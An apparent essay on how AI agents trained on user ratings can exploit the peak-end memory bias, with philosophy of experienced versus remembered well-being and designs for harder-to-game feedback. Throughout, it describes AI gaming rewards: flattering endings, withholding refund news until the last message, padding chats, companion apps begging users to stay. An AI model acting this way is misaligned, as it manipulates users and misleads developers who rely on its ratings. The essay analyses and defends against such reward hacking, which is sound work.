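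An agent rewarded on a measure can also learn to improve its score without helping the user. If it earned points for smiles, it could learn to tell jokes instead of fixing a broken refund form. A tutor that lost points for frowns might avoid hard questions, because people frown when they concentrate. A racing heart can mean delight or alarm, so an agent rewarded for raising people's heart rates could learn to frighten them.

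Combining several measures makes this harder, but only when they fail in different ways. Suppose that each of two measures equals moment utility plus its own error. Averaging them halves the variance of the error if the errors are independent and equally variable. But a joke that produces both a polite smile and a polite "that's great" inflates both measures, so averaging does not remove this shared error, and training would favour such behaviour.

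In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continually record how much pleasure a person felt. An agent couldn't distort the readings of a perfect version with a polite smile. But flattery gives real pleasure, which the machine would record correctly.

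## The case for counting the memory

Even a perfect record of how the customer felt during the chat would leave out what she thinks of it afterwards. If she no longer minds the thirty-eight minutes of annoyance and would gladly use the chat again, why should that annoyance count for more than her own opinion?

Four main arguments support counting the memory. First, people go on enjoying or suffering from their memories after an episode ends. Second, people rely on memory when they choose what to do next. Third, they care how an episode or a life unfolds, not only how much pleasure it contains. Fourth, a person's considered judgement has special authority over what is good for that person. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

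### Memories that go on giving pleasure or pain

The simplest argument is that an episode's value includes the feelings it causes later, and remembering the episode causes such feelings, sometimes for decades. A holiday that leaves good memories is therefore better than an equally pleasant one that leaves none.

People who count experience moment by moment can accept all of this, because the pleasure of remembering also consists of moments, but they will ask how much of it there is. In his 2010 talk *The Riddle of Experience Vs. Memory*, Kahneman estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes in four years remembering a three-week trip to Antarctica, the best holiday of his life. Looking through his photographs would have taken another hour. Three weeks contain roughly 336 waking hours, so even with that hour included, the remembering would have to be more than two hundred times as intense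 as the trip to add as much pleasure. Bad memories can be more persistent, and someone who dreads every later examination may suffer more from the memory of the first one than from the examination itself. The memory of a refund chat is unlikely to cause much pleasure or suffering.

Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden suggested another version in 2005, which Mitrouchev quotes. A life can be seen as a growing stock of good and bad memories, like a photograph album, and the life with the most happiness over time may not produce the best album. On this view, memories might have value even when they aren't recalled, though it isn't obvious why. People do treasure having climbed a mountain that they rarely think about, but they may be treasuring the climb itself, which a false memory wouldn't give them.

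False memories are a problem for this argument. Suppose an agent ends a forty-minute chat by telling the customer how quickly they sorted everything out, and she comes to remember it that way. If pleasant memories are what matters, the agent has done her a favour. Mitrouchev compares such cases with the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people any experience they like. Nozick thought we have reason to refuse it, since we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. Mitrouchev argues that people who value only feelings can't object to a feeling on the grounds that it rests on a false belief, so they can't dismiss a memory for being inaccurate. That is a fair reply to them, but anyone who refuses the machine also has reason to refuse the agent's flattering version of the chat.

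### Choosing what to do again

The next argument is that memory should be the measure of how an episode went, because people use memory to decide whether to repeat an experience, and such a measure should guide that decision.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In *Living, and thinking about it*, a 2005 chapter, Kahneman and Riis describe a study of spring-break holidays by Wirtz and colleagues (2003). People's remembered enjoyment of the holiday predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, but their enjoyment at the time did not. Kahneman gives the example of a patient who has had two colonoscopies from different surgeons and goes back to the surgeon who left the less unpleasant memory.

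The second premise is doubtful because people can choose badly when they rely on memory. Kahneman and Riis attribute the choice of the longer cold-water trial to "misguided preferences". Whether it is good to make people want to return also depends on what they return to. A milder memory of a colonoscopy may bring a patient back for a useful test, but a fonder memory of a companion app may bring back someone who would be happier with friends. So even if memories predict repeat visits, they may not measure how good the visit was.

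Mitrouchev suggests that if remembered utility is what matters, and people already choose by it, then their choices may be the right guide to their welfare. He cites Akay and colleagues (2017), who found that British households' choices were, on average, very similar to those that would maximise their reported well-being. But surveys of well-being usually ask people to look back over their lives. If choices and survey answers both depend on memory, they could agree even if neither reflects what people experienced at the time.

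### The shape of a life

People also care about how things turn out. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman (1991) describes two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being, one that rises from deprivation through struggle to a contented old age and one that declines from bliss into misery. He expects most people to think the rising life better, although he says his argument needs only that this is a reasonable opinion. If well-being simply added up, a happy childhood would count the same whatever came later, but people don't judge a life that way when they read a biography.

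Kahneman and Riis disagree with Velleman, and apply the argument about the man who wins two prizes to whole lives. If a 60-year-old woman was much happier in one decade than in another, for example, they don't think it matters which decade came first. But Velleman also doubts that order matters by itself, so they disagree less than it seems. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and expects the politician to be indifferent if he knows nothing else about his life.

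Velleman cares about how events are connected. If a politician struggles for years and then wins an election, the victory makes the struggle worthwhile, whereas a lottery win would make it superfluous, even if the politician felt just as good from day to day. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage might become the foundation of a happy one, or they might end in divorce and an equally happy second marriage. Velleman thinks the first story is better for the person, though the feelings may be identical. Kahneman and Riis left out this information when they described the woman only by her levels of happiness.

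If Velleman is right, two lives can have the same moment utility $u(t)$ at every time $t$ and still differ in value. That would rule out any formula that uses only $u(t)$, including both the sum and the peak-end rule. So his argument supports judging the whole, but it doesn't support the particular judgements people made in the cold-water and film-clip experiments.

The same could be true of a chat. Suppose one agent asks ten dull questions because the answers will get the customer her refund, and another asks ten because it keeps losing the answers. She might feel the same throughout both and still have reason to think better of the first. But Velleman ties the value of a whole life to a creature's ability to care about it (he assumes that a cow lacks this ability and concludes that it can fare well only from moment to moment). People care very little about the story of a refund compared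 with the story of their marriage.

Other philosophers explain the appeal of a rising life differently. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds the idea plausible but asks what explains it, since the explanation determines what we should learn from it. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, allows a life's story to count only when it affects experience. *A new well-being atomism* argues that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments, but that a suitable account of those moments can include what matters about the story.

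Experiments on how people rate lives support Velleman less than one might expect. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) found that people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. People also rated a terrible life as better when it had moderately bad years added at the end. Similar years had less effect in the middle of a life.

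Velleman thinks a person can reasonably decline a few more good weeks that would spoil the ending of their life. But the James Dean effect is hard to accept as a general rule, because it implies that mildly pleasant years are a misfortune for whoever lives them. The effect looks more like the mistake people made with 2-5-8-4 than an appreciation of narrative.

These raters weren't remembering anything either, since they were judging other people's lives. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found that even events after someone's death, which that person could not have remembered, change how others rate the life. Caring about the shape of a life is therefore different from caring about the memories a person has.

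### A person's own verdict

The most direct argument is that people have the authority to decide, at least partly, what is good for them, and that their overall judgement of an episode is their decision about it. If so, anyone who overrules that judgement with a sum of slider readings needs a good reason.

Mitrouchev considers a patient who has had two colonoscopies, one lasting 8 minutes and one 24, and a planner who has to choose which to repeat. The shorter one has the higher sum of moment utility, but the patient remembers the longer one as less unpleasant because it ended gently. Mitrouchev leans towards going by the memory, since the aim is the patient's well-being rather than the planner's, and the memory is what matters to the patient.

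But the patient could mean two different things. One is "I know it hurt for much longer, and I still prefer a procedure that ends gently", which is a preference a planner should take seriously. The other is "The long one hurt less", which is a factual mistake, and the patient's authority over their own values doesn't make it true. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment made this mistake. People rarely make it when they compare records side by side, so many would probably reject their own duration neglect if they saw records of their own experiences.

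The timing of the rating is another difficulty. The customer gives five stars after her annoyance has ended, when she can forgive it without enduring any more. Twenty minutes earlier, she might have paid to make it stop. Kahneman describes this as a conflict between an experiencing self and a remembering self, and says that the experiencing self "has no voice" in choices about the future. We shouldn't take the two selves too literally, since the same person felt both the annoyance and the relief. People also often accept discomfort for a later benefit, but when they do so deliberately, they usually decide beforehand.

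### Why Kahneman changed his mind

In 1999, Kahneman equated happiness with average moment utility and regarded people's overall evaluations of their lives as flawed measures of it. By 2005 he had given up that view of evaluations, and he and Riis wrote that evaluation and memory matter in their own right because they affect decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives.

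The two standards can also give different results in practice. Kahneman and Riis report a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, in which overall evaluations of life correlated at only 0.38 with how the women had felt on a particular day. Income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction and at 0.05 with enjoyment of the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but felt slightly better.

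Kahneman went further in a 2018 interview with the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, which Mitrouchev quotes: "I gradually became convinced that people don't want to be happy". By "happy" he meant feeling good in the moment. He had come to think that people want to be satisfied with their lives, which they judge by what they remember and the story they tell. His theory of well-being therefore described something most people weren't trying to achieve. But he didn't adopt life satisfaction as the complete answer, and later said the problem baffled him.

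His reason depends on a testable claim about what people want. Mogilner and Norton (2018) asked thousands of people aged 18 to 81 whether they preferred experienced or remembered happiness. According to a summary reposted as Dr Happy's *There are different types of happiness; what kind do you value most?* (2019), the answers varied with culture and with the length of time people had in mind. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Westerners favoured fully experiencing the moment as a philosophy of life, but were less likely to follow it when they considered the next hour or day. That doesn't fit Kahneman's claim well, since he thought people wanted a good story, especially for their lives as a whole. However, the studies asked about remembered happiness, which isn't quite the same as life satisfaction.

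Even if everyone wanted a satisfying story, other things could still be good for them. Kahneman's change of mind is a good reason to stop treating memory as merely a faulty record of experience, but a weaker reason to stop measuring experience.

### A holiday that nobody will remember

In his 2010 talk, Kahneman asked the audience to imagine that at the end of their next holiday all their pictures would be destroyed and a drug would erase their memory of it. He then asked whether they would choose the same holiday.

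Suppose a beach holiday is worth 50 points while it lasts and 5 in memory, and a mountain trek is worth 30 while it lasts and 40 in memory. Someone who counts both will choose the trek, by 70 to 55. If a drug will erase their memory of the trip, they will choose the beach, by 50 to 30. A person who switches has learned that memory was an important part of why they wanted to go trekking.

The thought experiment doesn't show whether the memory of the trek should count for 40 points. The trekker may be overestimating how often they will recall it, given Kahneman's 25 minutes. Besides pleasant memories, the drug removes whatever the trekker learned in the mountains and the past they share with their companions, and either might have been the real reason for going. Anyone who would still pay for a holiday they will forget must think that experience is worth something without memory.

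An airline could ask the same question about its support chat. Even if a customer would forget the chat by evening, she would still want her refund in six minutes rather than forty. A student who forgot a lesson with an AI tutor would gain almost nothing from it, but only because she would lose the algebra. Forgetting that she enjoyed the lesson would matter much less, and her memory of enjoying it is closer to what a rating measures.

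### Prolonging a painful procedure

Doctors face a real version of this conflict, because they can leave a patient with a better memory of an examination by adding some mild discomfort at the end. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) considers whether they may do this in ordinary practice.

Armitage accepts that patients could benefit. Those with milder memories of the procedure may return for tests that catch disease early. Early treatment tends to be cheaper, which leaves more resources for other patients, and the groups that now attend least could gain the most. Extending the procedure by two minutes costs a clinic very little. But Armitage somewhat overstates the evidence, since the colonoscopy trial showed an effect on returning only after researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

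Consent is the main difficulty. Doctors needn't explain every detail of a procedure, but Armitage argues that they should explain more when patients are likely to consider a decision significant, and patients would surely consider extra pain with no immediate medical purpose significant. A doctor who adds it without telling them is being paternalistic. This goes further than a nudge, which leaves people free to choose otherwise, because patients can't refuse extra time they don't know about. Yet telling them might destroy the effect, as learning the truth can weaken a placebo. The patients in the trial didn't know which ending they received, so it can't show whether the effect would survive telling them.

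The comparison with placebos may be too pessimistic. A placebo depends on a belief that patients lose when they learn the truth, but a gentler last minute feels gentler whatever they know. The students who watched Fredrickson and Kahneman's films noticed that some clips were longer but neglected duration anyway. Still, explaining the extra time could draw patients' attention to it, so researchers would need to run the trial with patients who have been told. If the effect disappeared, doctors would lose only a benefit that depended on keeping patients uninformed.

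Armitage also thinks the practice may violate the duty not to harm. Only the patient can say how bad the extra discomfort is, so a doctor who doesn't ask can't be sure that the expected benefit is larger. This standard is strict, since doctors often have to rely on averages and the longer ending in the trial added less than a minute on average, but it is another reason to ask the patient.

Finally, he considers the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts with both good and bad effects if they meet four conditions:

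1. The act isn't wrong in itself, apart from its harmful effects.
2. The doctor intends the good effect and does not intend the harm, either as an end or as a means.
3. The good effect can't be achieved without the harm.
4. The harm isn't disproportionate to the good.

Armitage thinks the practice probably meets the first condition but fails the second and third, and that the fourth is unclear. He says it fails the second because the doctor uses prolonged pain as the means to a better memory. That seems wrong, because under the peak-end rule a painless last minute would improve the memory more than a mildly painful one. The pain doesn't help, and the doctor would be glad if the patient felt nothing. But the doctor does intend to keep the instrument inside the patient for an extra minute, and someone who hasn't agreed to that might reasonably call it a harm in itself.

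His case on the third condition is stronger. There are other proven ways to encourage people to return, and Armitage cites evidence that easing the worst moment may do more than improving the last one. If better pain relief works just as well, there is no need to add discomfort. The fact that many patients return anyway proves little, since the added discomfort is meant to bring back those who wouldn't.

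Consent removes most of the problem, because the strongest objection is to prolonging a procedure secretly. People may accept some harm to themselves as a means to something they want, as kidney donors do, and a patient who wants an easier memory could reasonably agree to an extra minute of discomfort.

### Good endings and manipulative ones

Armitage's analysis suggests three questions about any ending that someone has arranged to improve a memory. Would the person accept it if they knew the reason? Who gains from the better memory? Does the ending conceal that the whole experience was worse?

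In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in AI systems. They use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as positive ratings, while harming people's long-term psychological well-being. They want systems to help users notice patterns in the relationship that the users wouldn't endorse on reflection. They also warn that the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. An honest explanation to the airline's customer might therefore have to mention that the agent was trained to end this way because earlier customers gave more stars when it did.

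The table applies the three questions to four invented endings.

| Ending | Would the person accept it if told why? | Who gains? | Does it conceal a worse whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor ends a hard lesson with two problems the student can solve, and explains why | Probably | The student, if she comes back and learns | No |
| A tutor ends with easy problems and tells her she has mastered the topic | No | The company, if she keeps subscribing | Yes |
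| A support bot apologises for a delay and explains what caused it | Probably | The customer and the airline | No |
| A support bot knows about the refund from the start but saves the news for its last message | No | The airline | Yes |

The two tutors may set the same easy problems. The first uses them to make a difficult lesson easier to return to, while the second uses them to make the student think she is ready for an exam that she will fail. The student could have spent those five minutes on harder problems, but the lost time is her own, and she can decide whether the easier ending is worth it. Kirk and colleagues ask whether an AI should satisfy people's immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit, and mention deliberately adding friction so that people don't lose their skills. A gentle ending could make that friction bearable, but a tutor trained only on remembered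 enjoyment would have an incentive to remove the friction altogether.

The apologetic support bot is harder to judge than it looks in the table. It deceives nobody about the delay, and the customer is better off for hearing the apology. But if the apology raises the rating from three stars to five, the rating will be bad training data, and the airline may never learn about the thirty-eight bad minutes.

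The customer's acceptance isn't always enough, either. A lonely user of a companion app might say she doesn't mind when the companion begs her to stay, even after someone explains the business reason for it. In that case, it is especially important to ask who gains from keeping her there.

### Counting both, or asking again with the full record

Kahneman and Riis recommend measuring experience and evaluation separately, but they have no general rule for deciding which matters more when the two disagree. If the French report less satisfaction than Americans only because French culture encourages grumbling, experience is the better measure of well-being. Within one country's politics, dissatisfaction might matter more, because dissatisfied people form movements and demand change. Velleman also thinks people have two sets of interests, one in how each moment goes and one in how their lives go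 as a whole, and that neither automatically overrides the other.

An agent in training needs something more definite, such as a weighted sum. Let $E$ be experienced utility, $R$ remembered utility and $\alpha$ the weight on experience:

$$W = \alpha E + (1 - \alpha) R.$$

In the earlier invented example, the forty-minute chat has an $E$ of −102 and the short one has an $E$ of 0, but both can have the same $R$. Any positive $\alpha$ therefore favours the short chat. If $\alpha$ is small, though, the agent can still raise $W$ by prolonging an unpleasant chat to improve the customer's memory of it. If one more minute at −3 would raise $R$ by one point, adding it increases $W$ whenever $\alpha$ is below a quarter. Somebody has to choose $\alpha$, and Velleman would add that some interests in a whole life can't be traded against moments, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

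The other middle position keeps the person's verdict but corrects the facts behind it. The airline could show the customer how long the chat took, what happened in it and how she had felt at each point, then ask for her overall judgement. If she lowers her rating, she has rejected the earlier one herself. If she still gives five stars because the refund was all she cared about, that is much harder to call a mistake. For a refund chat, this seems the most defensible standard, since it leaves the judgement to her without relying on her memory for the facts.

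Judging an experience from a record also has weaknesses. Whoever prepares the record can influence the verdict, particularly if the agent writes the summary, and people may answer differently depending on whether even an honest record is shown as a graph or a row of numbers. Reading about thirty-eight minutes of annoyance is also different from being annoyed for that long. Informed people can still give past experience little weight. Many of those who would accept agony during surgery if they would forget it afterward know exactly what they are agreeing to. A more accurate record won't change their minds, so anyone who thinks they are wrong needs an argument about the value of experience.

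## Ways of collecting feedback that are harder to game

Few customers will reread their chat before they rate it. The airline can still change when it asks for a rating, what the customer sees when she answers, and how much her answer counts in training. Each change prevents some ways of gaming the rating, but most also create a new one.

### Ratings at random moments

Psychologists use experience sampling to study daily life. A pager or phone goes off at random times, and people report how they feel right then. The airline could do much the same by showing a small prompt under a few randomly chosen messages. The customer doesn't have to remember anything, and the last message counts only if it is in the sample.

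Of the two ten-turn policies from earlier, the steady one has every turn at 6, and the back-loaded one has nine turns at 5 and then one at 9. If the airline picks three of the ten turns at random and averages the customer's ratings of them, each turn has a 3 in 10 chance of being picked and makes up a third of the average when it is. On average, each turn therefore contributes a tenth of its rating, as it would in the mean of all ten turns.

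The steady policy always scores 6. The back-loaded policy averages (5 + 5 + 9)/3 = 6.33 when the sample includes its excellent last turn, which happens 30% of the time, and 5 otherwise. Its expected score is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6.33 = 5.4, which equals its true mean and is lower than the steady policy's score. Under the earlier formula, which gave extra weight to the peak and the end, the back-loaded policy scored higher, 7.2 to 6.

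The price is noise. If the ratings of $n$ turns have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ randomly chosen ones has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} \times \frac{n-k}{n-1}}.$$

For the back-loaded policy, $\sigma^2$ is 1.44.

| Turns rated | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 1.20 |

With three ratings, a back-loaded chat still scores higher than a steady one 30% of the time. This noise slows learning but doesn't favour the wrong policy. A developer learns from many chats, and the average over 100 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.06, a tenth of the gap between the policies.

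An average still doesn't reflect how long the chat lasted. To include length, the airline could prompt the customer with the same probability $p$ in every minute, add up her answers and divide by $p$. The expected result is the sum of her moment utility over the whole chat. For her forty-minute chat with $p = 1/10$, she would answer about four prompts, and the expected result would be −102, with a standard deviation of about 61. This is far too noisy to judge one chat, but the airline could use it to judge thousands of chats together.

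Prompts also interrupt people, which can change the experience. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025) cites a finding that volunteers who took the drug DMT later reported stronger effects, and had a larger drop in depressive symptoms, if they didn't have to give ratings around the time of dosing. A refund chat is less delicate, but a customer who is already frustrated won't welcome a pop-up. The airline could prompt each customer only once and combine the answers across customers.

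An agent trained on ratings given at random moments can't score well through a good ending alone, but it can still raise its ratings by being agreeable throughout, for instance by putting off bad news until the customer has closed the chat. Researchers have long used experience sampling with people, but there seems to be no published experiment that trained a chatbot on ratings real users gave at random moments.

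### Hiding when the question will come

Random timing helps only if the agent can't work out which turns will be rated. Suppose the airline always asks the customer for a rating three times in ten turns, and the agent can see these requests. If it has seen three by the sixth turn, it knows that the last four won't be rated.

The airline can hide the prompts from the agent. It can also have a separate program decide, after each message is sent, whether to show a prompt, with the same probability every time. Even if the agent sees every prompt, it then can't use earlier ones to predict later ones. A closing survey can work similarly if it arrives after a random delay of an hour to a week, which gives the effect of a friendly goodbye time to fade.

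This costs almost nothing and stops an agent from choosing the moment of the rating, but it doesn't stop the agent from influencing who answers. If half of an airline's customers would give five stars and the other half would give two, the true average is 3.5. But if 80% of the happy customers answer and only 40% of the others do, the airline sees an average of 4. A falling response rate is therefore a warning sign in itself.

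### Averaging ratings of every turn

Rating every turn removes the sampling noise, but few customers would want to give forty ratings in one chat. Developers can have a model predict the ratings instead. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, using 6,474 assistant messages that 90 people in China had rated from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts, trips or a course of learning. A language model read a summary of each person's ratings on other kinds of task, then predicted that person's ratings on a new kind.

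Predictions from Wang and colleagues' evaluator correlated with the real ratings at only 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the best judge without access to a person's history. In a smaller test with 20 users, a stronger model reached 0.42. Averaging many predictions cancels their independent errors but leaves any error they share, such as a bias toward warm phrasing. Wang and colleagues recommend using their evaluator to screen models before studies with people, not to replace those studies.

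One benchmark inserts a new model's reply at a fixed point in an old conversation and predicts the user's rating. This makes it easy to compare models fairly. But each test covers only one reply, so it can't show whether a model would hold back good work until later in a conversation.

In the most direct test of training on averaged turn scores, averaging did not prevent reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to counsel simulated patients. A reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences scored each of up to four replies, and the conversation's reward was the mean score. The reward kept rising during training, while scores on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. The same thing had happened when they trained on one reply at a time. An agent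 trained on the average can still raise its reward by giving replies that the reward model overrates, and it can do so in every turn.

Averaging the ratings of individual turns also lets an agent raise its score by padding the conversation. A chat with one turn rated 1 and four rated 4 averages 3.4. If the agent adds five short, cheerful turns that each earn a 5, the average rises to 4.2, even though the customer needed twice as many turns to get the same refund.

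### Which turns get the credit

Recent work on training language-model agents addresses the related problem of how to divide a reward among turns. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) keeps a reward for the checked final result but adds credit for each stretch of work according to how the simulated user reacts, so turns no longer all get the same credit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that assigning credit from a final reward gets harder as interactions get longer.

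One solution is to compare each turn's reward with the average over a group of dialogues, as *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does when training models to play users. For a group of one steady and one back-loaded chat, that average is 5.7. Leaving out a scaling factor, each steady turn gets a credit of +0.3. In the back-loaded chat, the nine dull turns get −0.7 each and the last gets +3.3, for an average of −0.3. The steady chat still scores higher, and the training now discourages the dull turns specifically. If the reward had instead been a closing rating, with 7.2 for the back-loaded chat and 6 for the steady one, each dull turn would have earned +0.6.

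This method would also penalize the agent for asking a tedious question that makes a good answer possible later. To avoid that, the airline would have to give each turn some credit for the ratings that follow it.

Turn-level rewards often have little to do with how the user felt during the turn. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a simulated customer gives a closing score based on whether the agent solved the problem and on the customer's final emotional state. A model then scores each turn for things like empathy and following company rules. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) uses fixed rules about repetition, length and tone to set a sales agent's turn-level rewards. Such rewards may make an agent more polite, but they might not fall when a customer waits politely through thirty-eight useless minutes.

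Looking only at single turns can also mislead. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) describes five-turn conversations in which some harmful replies seemed acceptable one at a time but made the whole conversation worse. The best results came from also scoring the whole conversation and using that score to set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of simulated user. An airline could likewise use turn ratings to measure how the chat felt and separately check whether the money arrived.

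### Reconstructing the episode before rating it

The Day Reconstruction Method is a less intrusive substitute for experience sampling. People write down the day's episodes, with their start and end times, before they report any feelings, so that they recall the details first.

After a chat, the airline could show the customer its main stages (finding the booking, the broken form, the refund), ask how each one felt, and multiply each rating by the stage's duration in the chat log. This makes it much harder for the agent to gain by wasting time or adding a mild ending, even if the customer still remembers the chat as better than it was. Suppose her relief at the end makes her remember the first 38 minutes as −1 instead of −3. The total is then −38 + 12 = −26, which understates how bad the chat was but is still negative. It turns positive only if she remembers those minutes as better than about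 −0.3.

The survey takes her a few minutes, so fewer people will finish it. She still reports her feelings from memory, and a flattering recap can change how she remembers them, so the agent shouldn't write the list of stages. The evidence for the method comes from people recalling their days. In the vocabulary-app experiment described earlier, students did something similar when they rated a recording of their own screen page by page, but nobody trained the app on their ratings.

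### Whole transcripts and side-by-side comparisons

Raters who can see the transcript and its length, such as "40 minutes, 31 messages", don't have to remember how long the chat took. Seeing two chats at once helps more, since people mostly choose the lesser discomfort when they can compare. Bewley and Lecue did this when they collected human preferences about the behaviour of simulated agents. They showed pairs of short videos side by side, looping without a time limit, so that people could review every part. They hoped this would partly offset the peak-end effect but didn't test whether it did.

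Smith and colleagues compared ways of rating chatbots. Two of their bots were identical except that one had a minimum reply length. Workers who saw both bots' replies or conversations together chose the wordier bot 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the question and the format. When workers rated each bot separately, the wordier bot's estimated win rate was only 52% to 65%. Smith and colleagues think the side-by-side view made the difference in length more obvious. That sensitivity may be a strength, but these workers apparently liked long replies, so an agent that learned from their choices would learn to pad its answers.

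Developers can guard against padding by making sure that the reward model's scores depend little on length. Han and colleagues did this before training Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, and the average length of replies then changed by no more than 2%. The airline would also need to show how long the whole chat took, because a chat with long replies can still be short.

People can judge a bot differently when they chat with it than when they read its finished conversations. One of the bots in Smith and colleagues' study often made little sense in context. Workers who chose between its replies and a better bot's during a chat preferred the better bot 85% to 93% of the time, while those who compared finished conversations preferred it 54% to 70% of the time. The side-by-side methods took about six hours of paid work for each pair of bots and each question, while rating one bot on all three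 questions took about four and a half hours. The scores given at the end of single chats were also the least repeatable of all the measures, which is a reason to distrust them even if endings had no special weight.

The two chats should begin with the same request. Otherwise an agent may win because it happened to get an easy refund. *InterMT* (2025) compares complete conversations that share an opening question. The two chats should also differ in more than their last turn. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that the conversations in standard preference data differ mainly in the final turn, so a reward model learns little about judging the rest. It instead creates pairs whose quality differs throughout the conversation. A reward model trained on these pairs agreed more closely with another language model's judgements of whole conversations, but that isn't evidence that it agrees more closely with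 people.

### Correcting for the rater's bias

If the airline knew how its customers turn moments into ratings, it could undo the distortion. With the earlier weights (0.5 on the mean and 0.25 each on the peak and the end), it could calculate

$$\text{mean} = \frac{R - 0.25 \times \text{peak} - 0.25 \times \text{end}}{0.5}.$$

For the back-loaded chat, this gives (7.2 − 2.25 − 2.25)/0.5 = 5.4, the right answer. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles any random error in the rating.

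The formula is useful if a few hundred customers rate every turn and the airline applies the weights it learns from them to everyone else. If every customer rated every turn, the airline wouldn't need it. Chu and colleagues fitted weights of this kind, which depended on a turn's position in a search session. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) predicted closing ratings for a voice assistant partly from features of the last turn and partly from the average estimated satisfaction over all turns, though only ten people supplied the ratings. Both studies were meant to predict people's overall ratings, not to remove a bias from them.

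The main difficulty is deciding what counts as bias. Two customers might give the back-loaded chat the same high rating, one because she has forgotten the dull middle and the other because she remembers it but thinks a good ending makes up for it. Correcting the rating helps the first customer but overrides what the second wants. The hidden record in the model by Early and colleagues can represent either a bias or a real preference about order, so the airline can't tell which customer it has by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

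An airline could show a random half of its customers the record of their chat before they rate it. If the ending has a weight of 0.25 in ratings given without the record and 0.10 in ratings given with it, then people give up roughly 0.15 of that weight once reminded of the whole chat. The comparison should cover customers with the same outcome, since a last message that brings good news deserves some weight. The remaining 0.10 could also be a mistake that the record didn't fix.

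A correction can also stop working once an agent trains against it. If the correction discounts only the last turn, the agent can learn to be charming one turn earlier and finish with a plain "Goodbye". Early and colleagues expect real ratings to be noisier and scarcer than the artificial scores they used, so it is unknown whether a learned correction would still work in training on real customers' ratings.

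Differences in how generously people score are easier to correct for. Wang and colleagues did this by adjusting the predictions to each person's past ratings. One version shifts a person's predicted scores until their average matches that person's historical average. This improved agreement with the real ratings, but if used carelessly it would hide real progress, because an agent that pleased everybody more would end up with the same average as before. To compare models, they used another adjustment, which preserves the differences between the models.

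### Limiting what approval can buy

The airline can also leave the ratings as they are and limit their influence. If the reward is helpfulness plus $w$ times approval, enough approval can make up for any loss of helpfulness. Suppose a customer asks for a refund without saying which of her two flights she means. Asking which one scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for approval, and a warm goodbye scores 3 and 9. The goodbye earns the higher reward if $w$ is above 5/7 (about 0.71), so a low weight prevents this mistake. But a warm answer that leaves out a deadline might score 7 and 9, which earns more than a complete answer scoring 8 and 2 if $w$ is above 1/7.

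In Meta's live test, goodbyes became more common even with the lower of the two weights on hearts, so a small weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work: pursue hearts only if the helpfulness score stays high. A goodbye would then be acceptable only where the user expects the conversation to end. In the example, a minimum helpfulness score of 6 rules out the goodbye however many hearts it would earn. That minimum still allows the answer that omits the deadline, so a developer would also want a low weight on hearts.

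An agent under such a rule can let helpfulness fall to just above the minimum. Meta's helpfulness model judges replies individually, so an agent can also exploit the score by giving forty helpful replies in a chat that should have taken six. For the airline, the condition should include measures that the agent can't improve just by talking, such as whether the refund arrived and how long the customer spent getting it. Weights on user approval have been tested live on a large scale, but Han and colleagues did not test the conditional version.

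Baldo and colleagues tried a third approach. Every five training steps, a second language model read a sample of replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and wrote a penalty for any new one it found. Another model then subtracted half a point from a reply's reward for each bad habit it contained. In counselling, the final benchmark score was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them. The patients in the benchmark were simulated and language models did the grading, so these scores don't measure real people's satisfaction.

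### Auditing a trained agent

None of these measures is secure enough for a company to stop checking. An audit needs a second measure that the agent never trains on. For the airline, this could be random-moment ratings from a small share of chats, together with bank records of which refunds arrived. It should assign customers at random to the old agent and the new one during the same weeks, because comparing March with July would mix up the training with the summer holidays. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

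| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rating (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Last turn (−10 to 10) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Middle turns (−10 to 10) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Refunds that arrived | 81% | 80% |

The closing rating rose by half a star, which on its own would look like success. The last turn improved by 2 points while the middle got worse by 0.5, so the gap between them widened by 2.5. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 4 and the airline has 400 in each of the four groups, the standard error of the change in the gap is 0.4, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in the middle is less certain, since its standard error is about 0.28. But neither the middle ratings nor the refunds improved along with the closing rating.

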